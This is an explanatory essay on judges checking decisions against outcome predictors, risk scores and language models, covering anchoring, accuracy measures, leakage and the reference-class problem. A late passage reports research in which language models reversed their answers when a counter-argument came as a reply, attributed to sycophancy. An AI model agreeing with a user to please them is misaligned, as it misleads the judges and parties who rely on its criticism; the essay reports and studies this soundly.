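# Judges' Use of Statistical Predictions as a Second Opinion, and Its Limits

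## What it means to check a judgment against a prediction

Judges have long tested their decisions informally before making them final, by asking a colleague or looking up what other courts did on similar facts. They can now also compare their own view with a statistical or language model's estimate of how the case will come out, or of some fact that matters to the case. Researchers disagree about how useful this comparison is and whether judges should make it at all.

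Suppose a judge has heard a homeowner's claim against a builder over a leaking roof, believes the homeowner, and has drafted a judgment in her favour. He then runs the case through a prediction tool, which shows that 80% of such claims fail.

The judge might ignore the prediction and sign the draft. He might reread the file, since claims like this one may tend to fail on a point he passed over quickly, such as a missed deadline or a clause limiting the builder's liability. He might check which cases the prediction counts as similar, and find that most of the losing homeowners had no expert's report, whereas this one has. Or he might lose confidence in his draft and rewrite the judgment for the builder. Rereading the file could also lead him to rule for the builder, but he would then have a legal reason, such as the missed deadline, which he could state in the judgment and the homeowner could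 challenge on appeal. If the 80% figure itself changed his mind, he would have no such reason to give.

### Three tools and three tasks

The figure in the example came from an outcome predictor, a model that predicts how a court will decide a case. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, confine the term to models that forecast the final decision, such as guilty or not guilty, or judgment for one side or the other. Developers train such a model on past cases with known results, and it applies the patterns it finds to a new case. The patterns may involve legally relevant facts (such as whether the parties signed a confidentiality agreement), the wording of a document, or details with no bearing on the merits (such as which lower court heard the case first).

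Forecasting a decision is a different task from making one. For this reason, Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, reject a comparison with medicine that supporters of these tools sometimes make. A doctor arguably ought to consult software that recognises skin cancer better than doctors do, but that software performs the same task as the doctor, and a microscope can show which of them is right. An outcome predictor is more like software that forecasts the doctor's diagnosis before anyone uses the microscope. If the doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and the software predicted it, the prediction counts as correct. A legal predictor's forecast of a mistaken judgment also counts as correct, so the 80% in the example may include homeowners who should have won.

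A risk score estimates a future event that matters to a decision, without predicting the decision. In American criminal courts the event is usually a rearrest, a new conviction or a failure to turn up in court, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain in their review of the field. The best-known instruments, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, work from recorded facts such as age, the charge and criminal history. The judge has those facts too, and has also seen the defendant, whose remorse or gang tattoo appears in no database. (Demeanour and the judge's own tiredness may also colour the judgment, and they carry little or no information.)

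Unlike an outcome predictor, a risk score can be checked against a fact in the world, because a defendant whom the judge releases either comes to court or doesn't. For that reason Bex and Prakken, who call such tools "algorithmic experts", don't object to them in principle, and want rules of admissibility like those for human experts. Even with a perfect score, a judge would still have to decide whether a 30% chance that a defendant misses his hearing is too high, and a sentencing judge would also have to weigh deterrence and retribution.

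The newest option is a general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A judge can ask it how it would decide, or paste in a draft and ask for the weak points. The reply reads like a colleague's opinion, so a judge could easily mistake it for a forecast of what colleagues would do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) give good reason to doubt that it is one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the papers of a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The papers varied in whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which the experimenters regarded as legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy made no significant difference to its decisions. The judges were swayed by sympathy, but precedent had no significant effect on them.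 When precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time.

The percentages are rough because only 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, and Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. But tests on many other models largely confirmed the pattern, and GPT-4o's answer would have been a poor prediction of how those 31 judges decided.

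A model's answer also depends on how well each side is argued. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, had four language models write arguments for each side, and asked 20 model set-ups to pick the winner. Each advocate model argued a randomly assigned side, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on which model was judging. Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should be open to argument. But it complicates using a model to criticise a draft judgment, which is itself an argument for its own result, and usually a competent one. A model that approves of the draft may be responding to the advocacy, though this is an inference, because Suttle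 and Lillis did not test drafts. Asking for the best argument against the draft seems safer than asking for a verdict, because the judge can test each point against the law and the file, whatever result the model favours.

### Before, during or after

Judges can use any of these tools before they form a view, while they are forming it, or after they have drafted a decision. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* gives an example of the first, in which a judge asks for a primer on an industry's vocabulary before an expert testifies. An American federal judge, writing in Judicature, tested language models while working on a case, using them to find documents, summarise testimony and produce a rough draft of an opinion. The judge in the roof case used the tool as a post-decision check, in which a judge records a decision or drafts the judgment before seeing the machine's output.

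The order matters mainly because of anchoring, in which a number or suggestion seen first pulls later judgments toward it. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, describes several competing explanations. According to one leading explanation, people start by supposing that the number might be right and recall whatever supports it. Even if they then reject the number, that supporting material comes to mind most easily when they look for a better answer. A judge who sees the 80% before opening the file may therefore read the file for reasons why the homeowner should lose.

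A written draft gives some protection against anchoring, but less against automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different conclusion. Even a roll of dice can anchor someone who places no trust in it, but automation bias comes from trusting the machine too much, which a judge can do at any stage. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the European Union's AI Act also uses the term, describing it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

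Auxiliary use means that a judge consults a prediction but remains free to ignore it and bases the decision on other, legal reasons. In delegation, the prediction determines the result, either because a rule requires it or because the judge has stopped reasoning through the case. A fair test is whether the remaining reasons would support the decision if the prediction were removed. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compare proper use to the way judges treat law journals. A court checks that a journal is worth having, and the judge then considers an article's arguments without copying its conclusion. They also warn that judges whose courts tell them to consult a predictor may feel pressure to accept its answer as correct. Use may therefore stop being auxiliary even when judges are formally free to ignore the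 output.

Such checks seem rare so far. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed American federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 38.4% of respondents never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Among the judges who did, 30% used them most often for legal research and fewer than 5% to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

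Two parts of fair procedure, the duty to give reasons and contestability, explain why auxiliary use requires legal reasons. The duty to give reasons obliges a court to explain its decision on grounds that the parties and an appeal court can examine. The European Court of Human Rights says in *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* that the duty is meant to guard against arbitrariness by letting the parties understand the decision and see that the court has heard them. In *Flannery*, which the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row quotes in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, the English Court of Appeal said fairness requires that the parties, above all the losing one, be "left in no doubt why they have won or lost". Contestability is the parties' practical ability to learn what influenced a decision and to answer it. The legal scholar Peter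 Cane, whom Suttle and Lillis quote, says a fair hearing includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties have had a chance to answer.

### How judges do without a machine

American asylum decisions show how widely judges in the same court can differ. TRAC, a nonprofit data project, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that one San Francisco immigration judge granted 97.1% of claims over the six years to August 2025, while another granted 4.8%. In New York, the highest rate was 92.4% and the lowest was 2.6%. The agency in charge says it assigns cases at random within a court. TRAC reasons that if assignment is random and each judge hears enough cases, every judge gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so the merits cannot explain the gap.

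The evidence that judges tire is weaker than its fame suggests. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of research on judges, describes a study of Israeli parole hearings in which a prisoner's chance of parole fell from about 69% at the start of the day to under 20% just before lunch. Critics then pointed out that prisoners with lawyers came early in each session, and that they are about twice as likely to get parole as those without.

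There is much more evidence on anchoring. Judges in one experiment awarded eight times as much to a plaintiff who mentioned having seen a similar plaintiff win $415,300 on a television court show. In another, judges fined a nightclub three times as much when its name was Club 11,866 as when it was Club 58. German judges' sentences shifted with a roll of the dice. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. In the studies with a control group, they found an average effect of a little over half a standard deviation, though there was some sign that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 measured effects from all fields, reports a large effect overall but a small or absent one for numbers that merely happen to be in view. That casts some doubt on the nightclub result, but it is less reassuring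 about predictions, which bear directly on the question before the judge. The legal experiments concern amounts, such as damages and prison terms, and a percentage could well affect a yes-or-no ruling differently.

Rachlinski and Wistrich caution that the literature as a whole probably makes judges seem worse than they are, because scholars look for judges' failings. They also note that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases come out wrong because of those failings.

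### The case for checking and the case against

The argument for a check starts from the asylum figures. If the outcome depends heavily on which judge hears the case, it is useful for a judge to learn that he is out of line, because equality before the law requires treating like cases alike. Consulting colleagues is already respectable, and if most competent judges would decide the other way, that is some evidence, though only some, that they are right. A prediction might also prompt a tired or anchored judge to reread the file. These are reasonable grounds for giving judges some check, but they don't establish that a predictor is a good one. A model trained on the San Francisco decisions would learn from both the judge who grants nearly everything and the judge who grants almost nothing, and there is no reason to think the right answer is their average.

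The first objection to checking a judgment against a prediction is the fear of trial by statistics. A bank that refuses a loan because people with the applicant's profile often default may do well over thousands of loans while treating this applicant unjustly. Likewise, the homeowner has a right to a decision about her own roof, and a frequency among past claims need not hold for hers. Correlations can also bring in grounds that no court could state. Bex and Prakken imagine a judge explaining that one defendant must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice from the Upper East Side does not. They conclude that judges should not use predictors that cannot provide legal grounds for their output.

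The other objection is that the written reasons may hide what really influenced the judge. Judges' reasons are already an imperfect record. Posner and Saran point out that the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, judges setting bail have told researchers that they weighed a range of factors, but in practice they relied almost wholly on the prosecutor's recommendation, though prosecutors probably look at the same factors. Judges also cannot always put aside what they have seen. In an Arizona experiment on a sexual assault trial, 49% of judges who had not seen damaging testimony about the complainant convicted, compared with 20% of those who had read it and ruled it inadmissible. (In similar experiments on police searches, judges did ignore what they were supposed to ignore.) The defence at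 least sees a prosecutor's recommendation and can answer it. If the judge in the roof case gives way to the 80% figure and then writes sound legal reasons for the builder, the homeowner cannot know that the figure existed, and so has no chance to point out that the losing claims lacked an expert's report.

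## How outcome predictors are built and how accurate they are

Even if the homeowner learned of the 80% figure, she could not rebut it without knowing whether the developers trained the model on legally relevant facts, court records or text. Their choice largely determines whether the judge gets a legal reason along with the forecast.

### Coded facts, court records and text

To build a factor-based model, people read each past case and record which factors it contains from a list of legally relevant facts. Kevin Ashley, a longtime AI and law researcher, and his students built well-known examples for American trade-secret disputes. Their factors include whether the information gave its owner a competitive advantage, whether the other side had signed a confidentiality agreement, and whether a competitor could have worked out the design from public information. The program then relates combinations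 of factors to the side that won. An early model for Canadian tax cases did this by finding the past cases most similar to the new one and predicting the same result. Other programs learn statistical weights or apply relations that people entered by hand. Bex and Prakken report that the version with hand-entered relations was the most accurate in one set of trade-secret experiments, at 91%.

A judge using such a model enters the factors of the new case and receives a predicted winner with an argument. In Bex and Prakken's example, the model predicts that the plaintiff will win even though competitors could have reverse-engineered the product. The argument is that plaintiffs won earlier cases that had the same weakness but where the information gave a competitive advantage. The judge can look up those precedents and disagree with the comparison. Bex and Prakken report that accuracy in trade-secret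 cases reached 88% in one study and 92% in another.

Coding cases by hand has the drawbacks of taking a lot of work and already involving legal interpretation. The second is a problem for a judge who wants a check on his own reading. If the judge in the roof case overlooked a clause limiting the builder's liability when he wrote his draft, he would probably leave it out of the coded facts too, and the prediction would be based on the same mistake.

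Models that use case data avoid the labour by relying on details that courts record anyway. Daniel Katz and colleagues built one for the US Supreme Court, with inputs such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from. Their model is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the case. It learns from past terms which combinations of details tended to go with a reversal, and predicts "affirm" or "reverse" for a new case. It cannot explain its prediction in legal terms, because none of its inputs concern the merits. The best explanation available, in Bex and Prakken's simplified version, is that the court usually affirms in economic cases when Roberts is chief justice.

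A text-based model takes in the words of a document, such as a statement of the facts, and learns which words and phrases went with which result. Although the model reads legal text, the patterns it learns may not be legal reasons. In one model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, the three phrases that pointed most strongly to a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which a court could give as a reason. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that systems that classify outcomes from text often fail to produce usable justifications tied to legal concepts. Newer text models use transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, which interpret each word using the words around it. They pick up far more than phrase counts can, but they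 still learn only correlations with results.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Suppose a predictor gives each building claim either an 80% or a 40% chance of failing, and its developers count anything above 50% as a prediction of failure. They test it on 100 invented claims whose results they did not use to build it.

| Stated chance of failure | Prediction | Claims that failed | Claims that succeeded | Total |
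|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | Succeeds | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All claims | | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Here the model predicts failure in 50 cases and is right in 40, and it predicts success in another 50 and is right in 30, so its accuracy is 70%. Precision is the share of correct predictions among those of one kind, which is 80% for failure and 60% for success. A judge who sees a prediction of failure needs the precision for failure, because the overall accuracy slightly understates how reliable that prediction is.

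Calibration compares the stated percentages with what happened. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims in its upper group failed and 40% of those in its lower group did. If it had stated 99% and 1% for the same two groups, its accuracy and precision would not change at all, but a judge would take its forecasts far too seriously. (Even perfect calibration would not make it 80% likely that a competent judge would reject this homeowner's claim, because the judge knows things about her case that the model does not.)

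An accuracy figure also means little unless the reader knows how accurate a model would be if it always gave the same answer. In the table, always answering "fails" would be right 60% of the time, so the predictor improves on that by ten points. Bex and Prakken point out that more than 90% of criminal cases that reach a court end in conviction, so anyone can predict criminal verdicts with over 90% accuracy by always answering "guilty". The European Court of Human Rights finds a violation in about 76% of its cases, so a text model that was right 75% of the time would do slightly worse than always answering "violation". That comparison holds only if the test cases had the same mix of results as the court's real caseload. If the test cases were split equally between violations and non-violations, the figure to beat would be 50%. The trained model can also identify some cases without a violation,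 which a model that always answers "violation" cannot.

For risk scores, researchers often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen claim that failed than to a randomly chosen claim that succeeded, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the claims in the table, the invented predictor ranks such a pair correctly 50% of the time and ties about 42% of the time, so its AUC is about 0.71.

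Real risk scores perform at about that level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine instruments used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The AUC is attractive because it doesn't require a cutoff for "high risk", but it measures only ranking. A score could rank defendants roughly correctly and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level, and very few validation studies report calibration. A judge who reads that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing his hearing will often have no evidence that about 30% of such defendants miss theirs.

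### Leakage

A test can also overstate a model's accuracy if the model is given information that would not exist at the moment of use, a fault known as leakage. The best-known example dates from 2016, when Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their model had matched 79% of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on three articles of the human rights convention. The Daily Telegraph announced an artificially intelligent "judge" that could predict verdicts. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, objects that the system did not predict anything, because it needed most of the text of the decision it was supposed to forecast. Judges write that text after deciding the case and, as Bex and Prakken put it, they write "towards" the decision. A judge who has found a violation will naturally describe the facts in a way that leads up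 to that finding, so the model can pick up the result from the description.

The fault is very common. Prakken cites a survey by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who examined 171 papers that claimed to predict judgments. In 159 of them (93%), the system needed the decision it was supposed to predict. The systems in the other 12 papers were all less than 80% accurate.

A judge checking his own decision could cause leakage by entering his draft judgment, the closest document he has to the published judgments the model was trained on. The model would probably detect which outcome the draft favored and return his own conclusion as a forecast. To avoid this, he would need to enter material that existed before he decided, such as the pleadings and the evidence, but a model trained on finished judgments may handle those badly.

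Leakage also occurs when researchers shuffle cases from many years and train on a random part of them, because the model then learns from decisions made after some of those it has to predict. Medvedeva and two colleagues built a model for the European Court of Human Rights that used only the kinds of information available, in principle, before the decision, and it was right about 75% of the time. When they trained it only on earlier cases, as any real user would have to, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on how recent the training cases were.

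### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions have the longest record. For the term that began in 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues gave a model six facts about each case, including the issue, the types of party and the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling. The model got 75% of cases right. The law professors and appellate lawyers they recruited got 59% right individually, or 66% when the researchers pooled the experts' votes on each case. Katz and colleagues later applied a random forest model to decisions from 1816 to 2015 and correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual votes.

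Both results look weaker when compared with always predicting "reverse." The court chooses its cases and tends to choose those it suspects the lower court got wrong. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that "reverse" was the right answer 73% of the time in the term that began in October 2024. Stiglitz reran the random forest on that term, and it scored 75%. When he limited it to facts known by the time of oral argument, it scored 73%, no better than always predicting "reverse."

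Stiglitz's own model does better. He took Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He gave it material from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, but left out the date of the ruling because a long delay can hint at a divided court. On the 2024 term, which he had kept out of training, the model correctly predicted 82% of cases and 74% of individual votes. People on a forecasting website correctly predicted 76% of cases and about 80% of votes, though they could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling. The court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model got about five more right than giving the same answer every time would have. Its probabilities for individual votes were well calibrated, off by about six percentage points on average.

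That is probably the best evidence so far that a predictor can work on real documents without leakage, but the model gives no legal reasons for its predictions. It learned, for example, that Justice Thomas tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sotomayor criticises the side defending the lower court's ruling. The model was most accurate, at 90%, on cases decided in June, which include many of the term's most controversial. Stiglitz attributes this to the justices dividing in those cases along ideological and other lines that the model tracks easily. A confident forecast in such cases reflects who sits on the court at least as much as what the law requires.

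### How much depends on the judge

American asylum cases allow a rough estimate of how much the judge's identity matters, because courts assign them at random within each location. Between 1981 and 2013, 441 immigration judges made 492,903 decisions and granted about 35% of claims, so always predicting denial would have been right about 65% of the time. A model given only the judge's identity was right 71% of the time, with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the applicant's nationality raised accuracy to 76%, and adding the date the case opened raised it to 78%. A model given everything on record by the end of the case, including about 70 further details about the hearings, reached 82%.

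Most of what the full model could predict was therefore predictable before anyone heard the applicant. The hearings may still have mattered a good deal, since whatever persuaded a judge in the remaining 18% of cases may never have entered the database. But judges with very high or very low grant rates were the easiest to predict, as one would expect if some of them had largely made up their minds in advance. Such a model can also go out of date quickly. Judges denied many Haitian applicants before 2009 and granted many after the earthquake of 2010, which no model could have predicted from the earlier cases.

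Later work builds a separate model for each judge. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 French appeal rulings on which parent a child should live with. French law lists the factors judges should consider in these cases without assigning them weights. Zambrano compared models trained on a single judge's rulings with a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings by all judges. He measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each outcome that the model finds. The best single-judge models scored 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, but they did not transfer well to other judges. The top score may overstate how well the method works, because mothers won 67% of the rulings and a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict. Zambrano also used a language model to extract the facts from the rulings, so leakage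 could account for part of the result, for instance if each judge has a habitual way of describing the parent who is about to win.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found something similar in bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates decide whether people accused of misdemeanours can be released without cash bail. Using 22,361 cases, they fitted a decision tree, at most five questions deep, to each of 21 magistrates. Depending on the magistrate, the tree matched between 75% and 100% of decisions. These figures overstate the trees' accuracy, because the researchers first excluded the cases that no good tree could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's total.

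The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of the discarded cases and traced each one to an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A judge who disagrees with a prediction might be wrong, but the prediction might also rest on wrong or missing data.

In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as before 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The 55% figure probably describes contested cases and not the whole caseload, because magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of the cases studied, and two people who refused at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time.

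These results imply a trade-off in designing a second opinion. A model trained on the judge's own rulings may be the most accurate, but it mostly reproduces his habits. It could help him notice when a draft departs from his usual practice, but not when that practice differs from his colleagues'. A model trained on the whole court's rulings comes closer to what his colleagues would do, but is likely to be wrong more often.

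### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers do not train general language models to forecast any particular court, but people have used them to do so. Stiglitz mentions an experiment by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several such models, prompted to predict the Supreme Court's 2023 term, got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly below human forecasters that term. Tests on past cases risk contamination, meaning that the answers may have been in the model's training data. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, give an example from programming, where OpenAI's original GPT-4 solved most competition problems published before its training data ended but failed on later ones. Similarly, a model may correctly predict a court ruling because newspapers reported it before the model's training ended.

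Most tests instead compare a model's decision in a case with people's decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average sentence than individual judges' sentences were, and the study concludes from this that properly prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

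The finding about consistency is useful, but the one about accuracy relies on a weak measure, the judges' average sentence. If three judges impose 4, 8 and 12 years, their average is 8 and they miss it by 2.7 years on average. A program that always answered "9 years" would miss it by only one year. It would score better than the judges without considering the case, and if the judges as a group were too harsh, the program would be too. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

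Other experiments change something that should not affect the answer and check whether it does. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases. They varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and whether the model had to give an interim view on guilt before its final one. Both changes affected GPT-4o's answers and, more weakly, GPT-5.2's, so later models may well be less affected still. Careful prompting did not reliably remove the effects in either model.

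Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models, which were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking). She compared their answers with human results from earlier studies. In a discrimination claim, the models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people awarded 3 times as much. An expert witness's university also influenced the models less than people. But four of the five models were more inclined than people to rate someone as more moral merely because a classmate had broken her tablet. The averages are rough because they are based on about ten answers per version of each case, and single answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination claim, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

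Suttle and Lillis had language models argue and decide split appeals, and their results are the most relevant for a judge who wants criticism of a draft. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. The judging models responded partly to legal substance. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real appeal beat the same model without one in all eight comparisons, though by small margins.

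The researchers then reran some of the trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, in 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1 and in 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed in 58% with GPT-5 nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. That set-up had seemed among the least swayed by advocacy in the main experiment, but it was probably closer to guessing than to judging independently. The cases were deliberately hard, and order might matter less in a one-sided case. A judge who consults a model on a close question could ask twice, with the sides reversed the second time, and disregard the answer if it changes.

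Arguing with the model is less reliable. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide on the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. When they sent the argument as a new question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials. When they sent it as a reply to the model's first answer, the rate rose to between 55% and 66%. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the argument came as a reply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in about a tenth of trials either way. With some models, then, a judge who defends his draft against the model's criticism may get it to agree without having answered the criticism.

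## What a prediction says about the case in front of the judge

Suppose the tool in the roof case has none of the faults described so far. Its developers tested it on later cases, kept the judgments out of its input, and found that 80% of the claims it predicted would fail did fail. The judge still has to work out what that figure implies about this homeowner's claim.

Babic, Chen and two colleagues wrote in the Harvard Business Review that a system trained on a person's past behaviour can forecast what that person would decide "absent lapses in rationality". On this view, the prediction is what the judge would decide when reasoning well, and if his draft differs, a lapse is the likely explanation. Bex and Prakken quote this claim and extend it from one person to judges in general. They ask whether a prediction gives the decision probability, the probability that a competent judge would decide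 this particular case in a given way. If it does, the predicted decision is in some sense the normal one, and a judge would need special circumstances to justify departing from it. Prakken quotes a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain their departures from predictions, and that those who departed too often would "have a problem".

The claim has some merit. A model that isn't given the hour of the hearing cannot reproduce the effect of the hour, so it averages over tired and rested judges. If lapses are rare and push in different directions, they will mostly cancel out. But lapses that push most judges the same way remain in the data, and the model learns them. Chen, who co-wrote the claim, also makes this point in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (2018). The paper reports that dissents on the US federal appeals courts become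 5 to 6 percentage points more likely in the quarter before a presidential election, against an average rate of 8%. (A larger dataset, which counts only dissents with a written opinion, shows a rise of about one point.) Chen concludes that accuracy "is not always a good thing", because a model has to include influences that have no place in a decision to predict well.

### From past cases to this one

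The 80% is a frequency among cases that courts have already decided. Bex and Prakken argue that applying this figure to the case about the homeowner's roof takes two steps, each of which needs assumptions.

The first step is to infer a model's accuracy on future cases from its accuracy on test cases. This works only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model got its test answers for the right reasons rather than from accidental features of the data. Any of these conditions can fail. Stiglitz gives examples from the US Supreme Court, where a new justice may change how the others vote and a technical field such as administrative law can become partisan. This step is difficult but not hopeless, because developers can keep checking the model's predictions against new decisions to see whether its accuracy holds.

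The step from future cases to this case is harder. In Prakken's example, 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week. If all we know about Claudia is that she is Italian, 98% is a sensible estimate of the chance that she does too. If we then learn that she has a pasta allergy, the estimate falls to zero. The statistic is still true of Italians, but it doesn't account for her allergy. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which group to use.

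In the roof case, the reference class is every claim the tool predicts will fail. To adopt 80% as the probability for this claim, the judge would have to assume that nothing else about it matters. But he has read the contract, heard the builder and seen the expert's report. Bex and Prakken conclude that it would be irrational for him to rely on the frequency. He should ask how likely the decision is given everything he knows, which requires thinking about the particulars of the case, as judges already do.

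An experiment by Stiglitz suggests that this further information can matter. When he retrained his Supreme Court model without the transcripts of oral argument, its accuracy fell from 82% to 71%, slightly worse than always predicting "reverse". The drop amounts to about six cases, so its exact size means little. But it is in the direction Bex and Prakken would expect, and a judge who has sat through the hearing has information that the weaker model lacked.

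A single accuracy figure can also average over two very different kinds of case. Bex and Prakken imagine a predictor that is always right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones, and that doesn't indicate which kind a case is. If 60 of its 100 predictions of failure concern clear cases and 40 concern hard ones, and it gets half of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy is 100% in clear cases and 50% in hard ones. The judge has to study the case to find out which kind he has, and Bex and Prakken say that he can then just as well ignore the prediction. That doesn't quite follow, because a judge can study a case and wrongly decide that it is clear, perhaps because he missed the clause limiting the builder's liability, and a surprising prediction might make him look again.

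### Attempts to rescue the number

One response to the reference-class problem is to narrow the class. The developers could report how often the tool is right about building claims in which the homeowner has an expert's report. Bex and Prakken call this a good idea in theory, but point out that someone must first choose the facts that define the subgroups, which amounts to modelling the legally relevant reasons. The subgroups also quickly become too small. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, so a collection of 1,000 past claims would contain, on average, about one case for each. This is a strong argument against ever reaching the exact probability for the homeowner's claim, but a weaker one against using cruder subgroups. If the failure rate dropped from 80% to 35% for claims with an expert's report, the judge would learn which fact accounted for the 80%, and he could discuss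 that fact in his judgment.

A second response is to use the probability that many models calculate for each case from all the features they have. Bex and Prakken reply that this number need not be related to how often the model is right. A model can give a wrong prediction a high probability, or its probabilities can be too extreme because extreme values help it sort cases. This depends on the model, however. Stiglitz's was well calibrated on individual votes.

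Even perfect calibration doesn't make a prediction a decision probability. Suppose the tool gives each of 100 claims an 80% chance of failing, and every competent judge would reject the same 80 and allow the other 20. The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet the decision probability is 100% for each of the 80 claims and 0% for each of the other 20. The 80% reflects information in the files that the tool doesn't have, not disagreement among judges.

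Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tested something close to this at the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes how its judges voted. They trained a language model on the court's older cases and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. At first its probabilities were off by about 24 percentage points on average. A standard correction, which made all its forecasts less confident, cut the error to 3 points. But the correction also widened the average gap between the model's probabilities and the share of judges who had voted for a violation, from 26 points to 37.

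The two results are compatible because only about 7% of the votes in the full dataset were split. A cautious forecast of 70% may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it is far from the 100% agreement of a unanimous seven-judge bench. On the split votes alone, the correction narrowed the gap from 41 points to 28, though Xu and colleagues suspect it did so only by pushing every forecast towards the middle. Training the model directly on the vote shares hardly helped. Their model was small by current standards, and a better one might come closer. The judges also deliberated before voting, so the votes are an imperfect guide to what each would have decided alone.

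Someone might also argue that a frequency, whatever its faults, has a firmer basis than one judge's opinion. Bex and Prakken answer with an urn that holds 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. If that is all you know, you should expect the ball on top to be red. But suppose the person who filled the urn tells you that she put in all the red balls first, then all the blue ones, and didn't shake it. It would now be foolish to stick to 80%. (Bex and Prakken suggest 20% instead, which is generous to red. If nothing has moved, the top ball is blue.)

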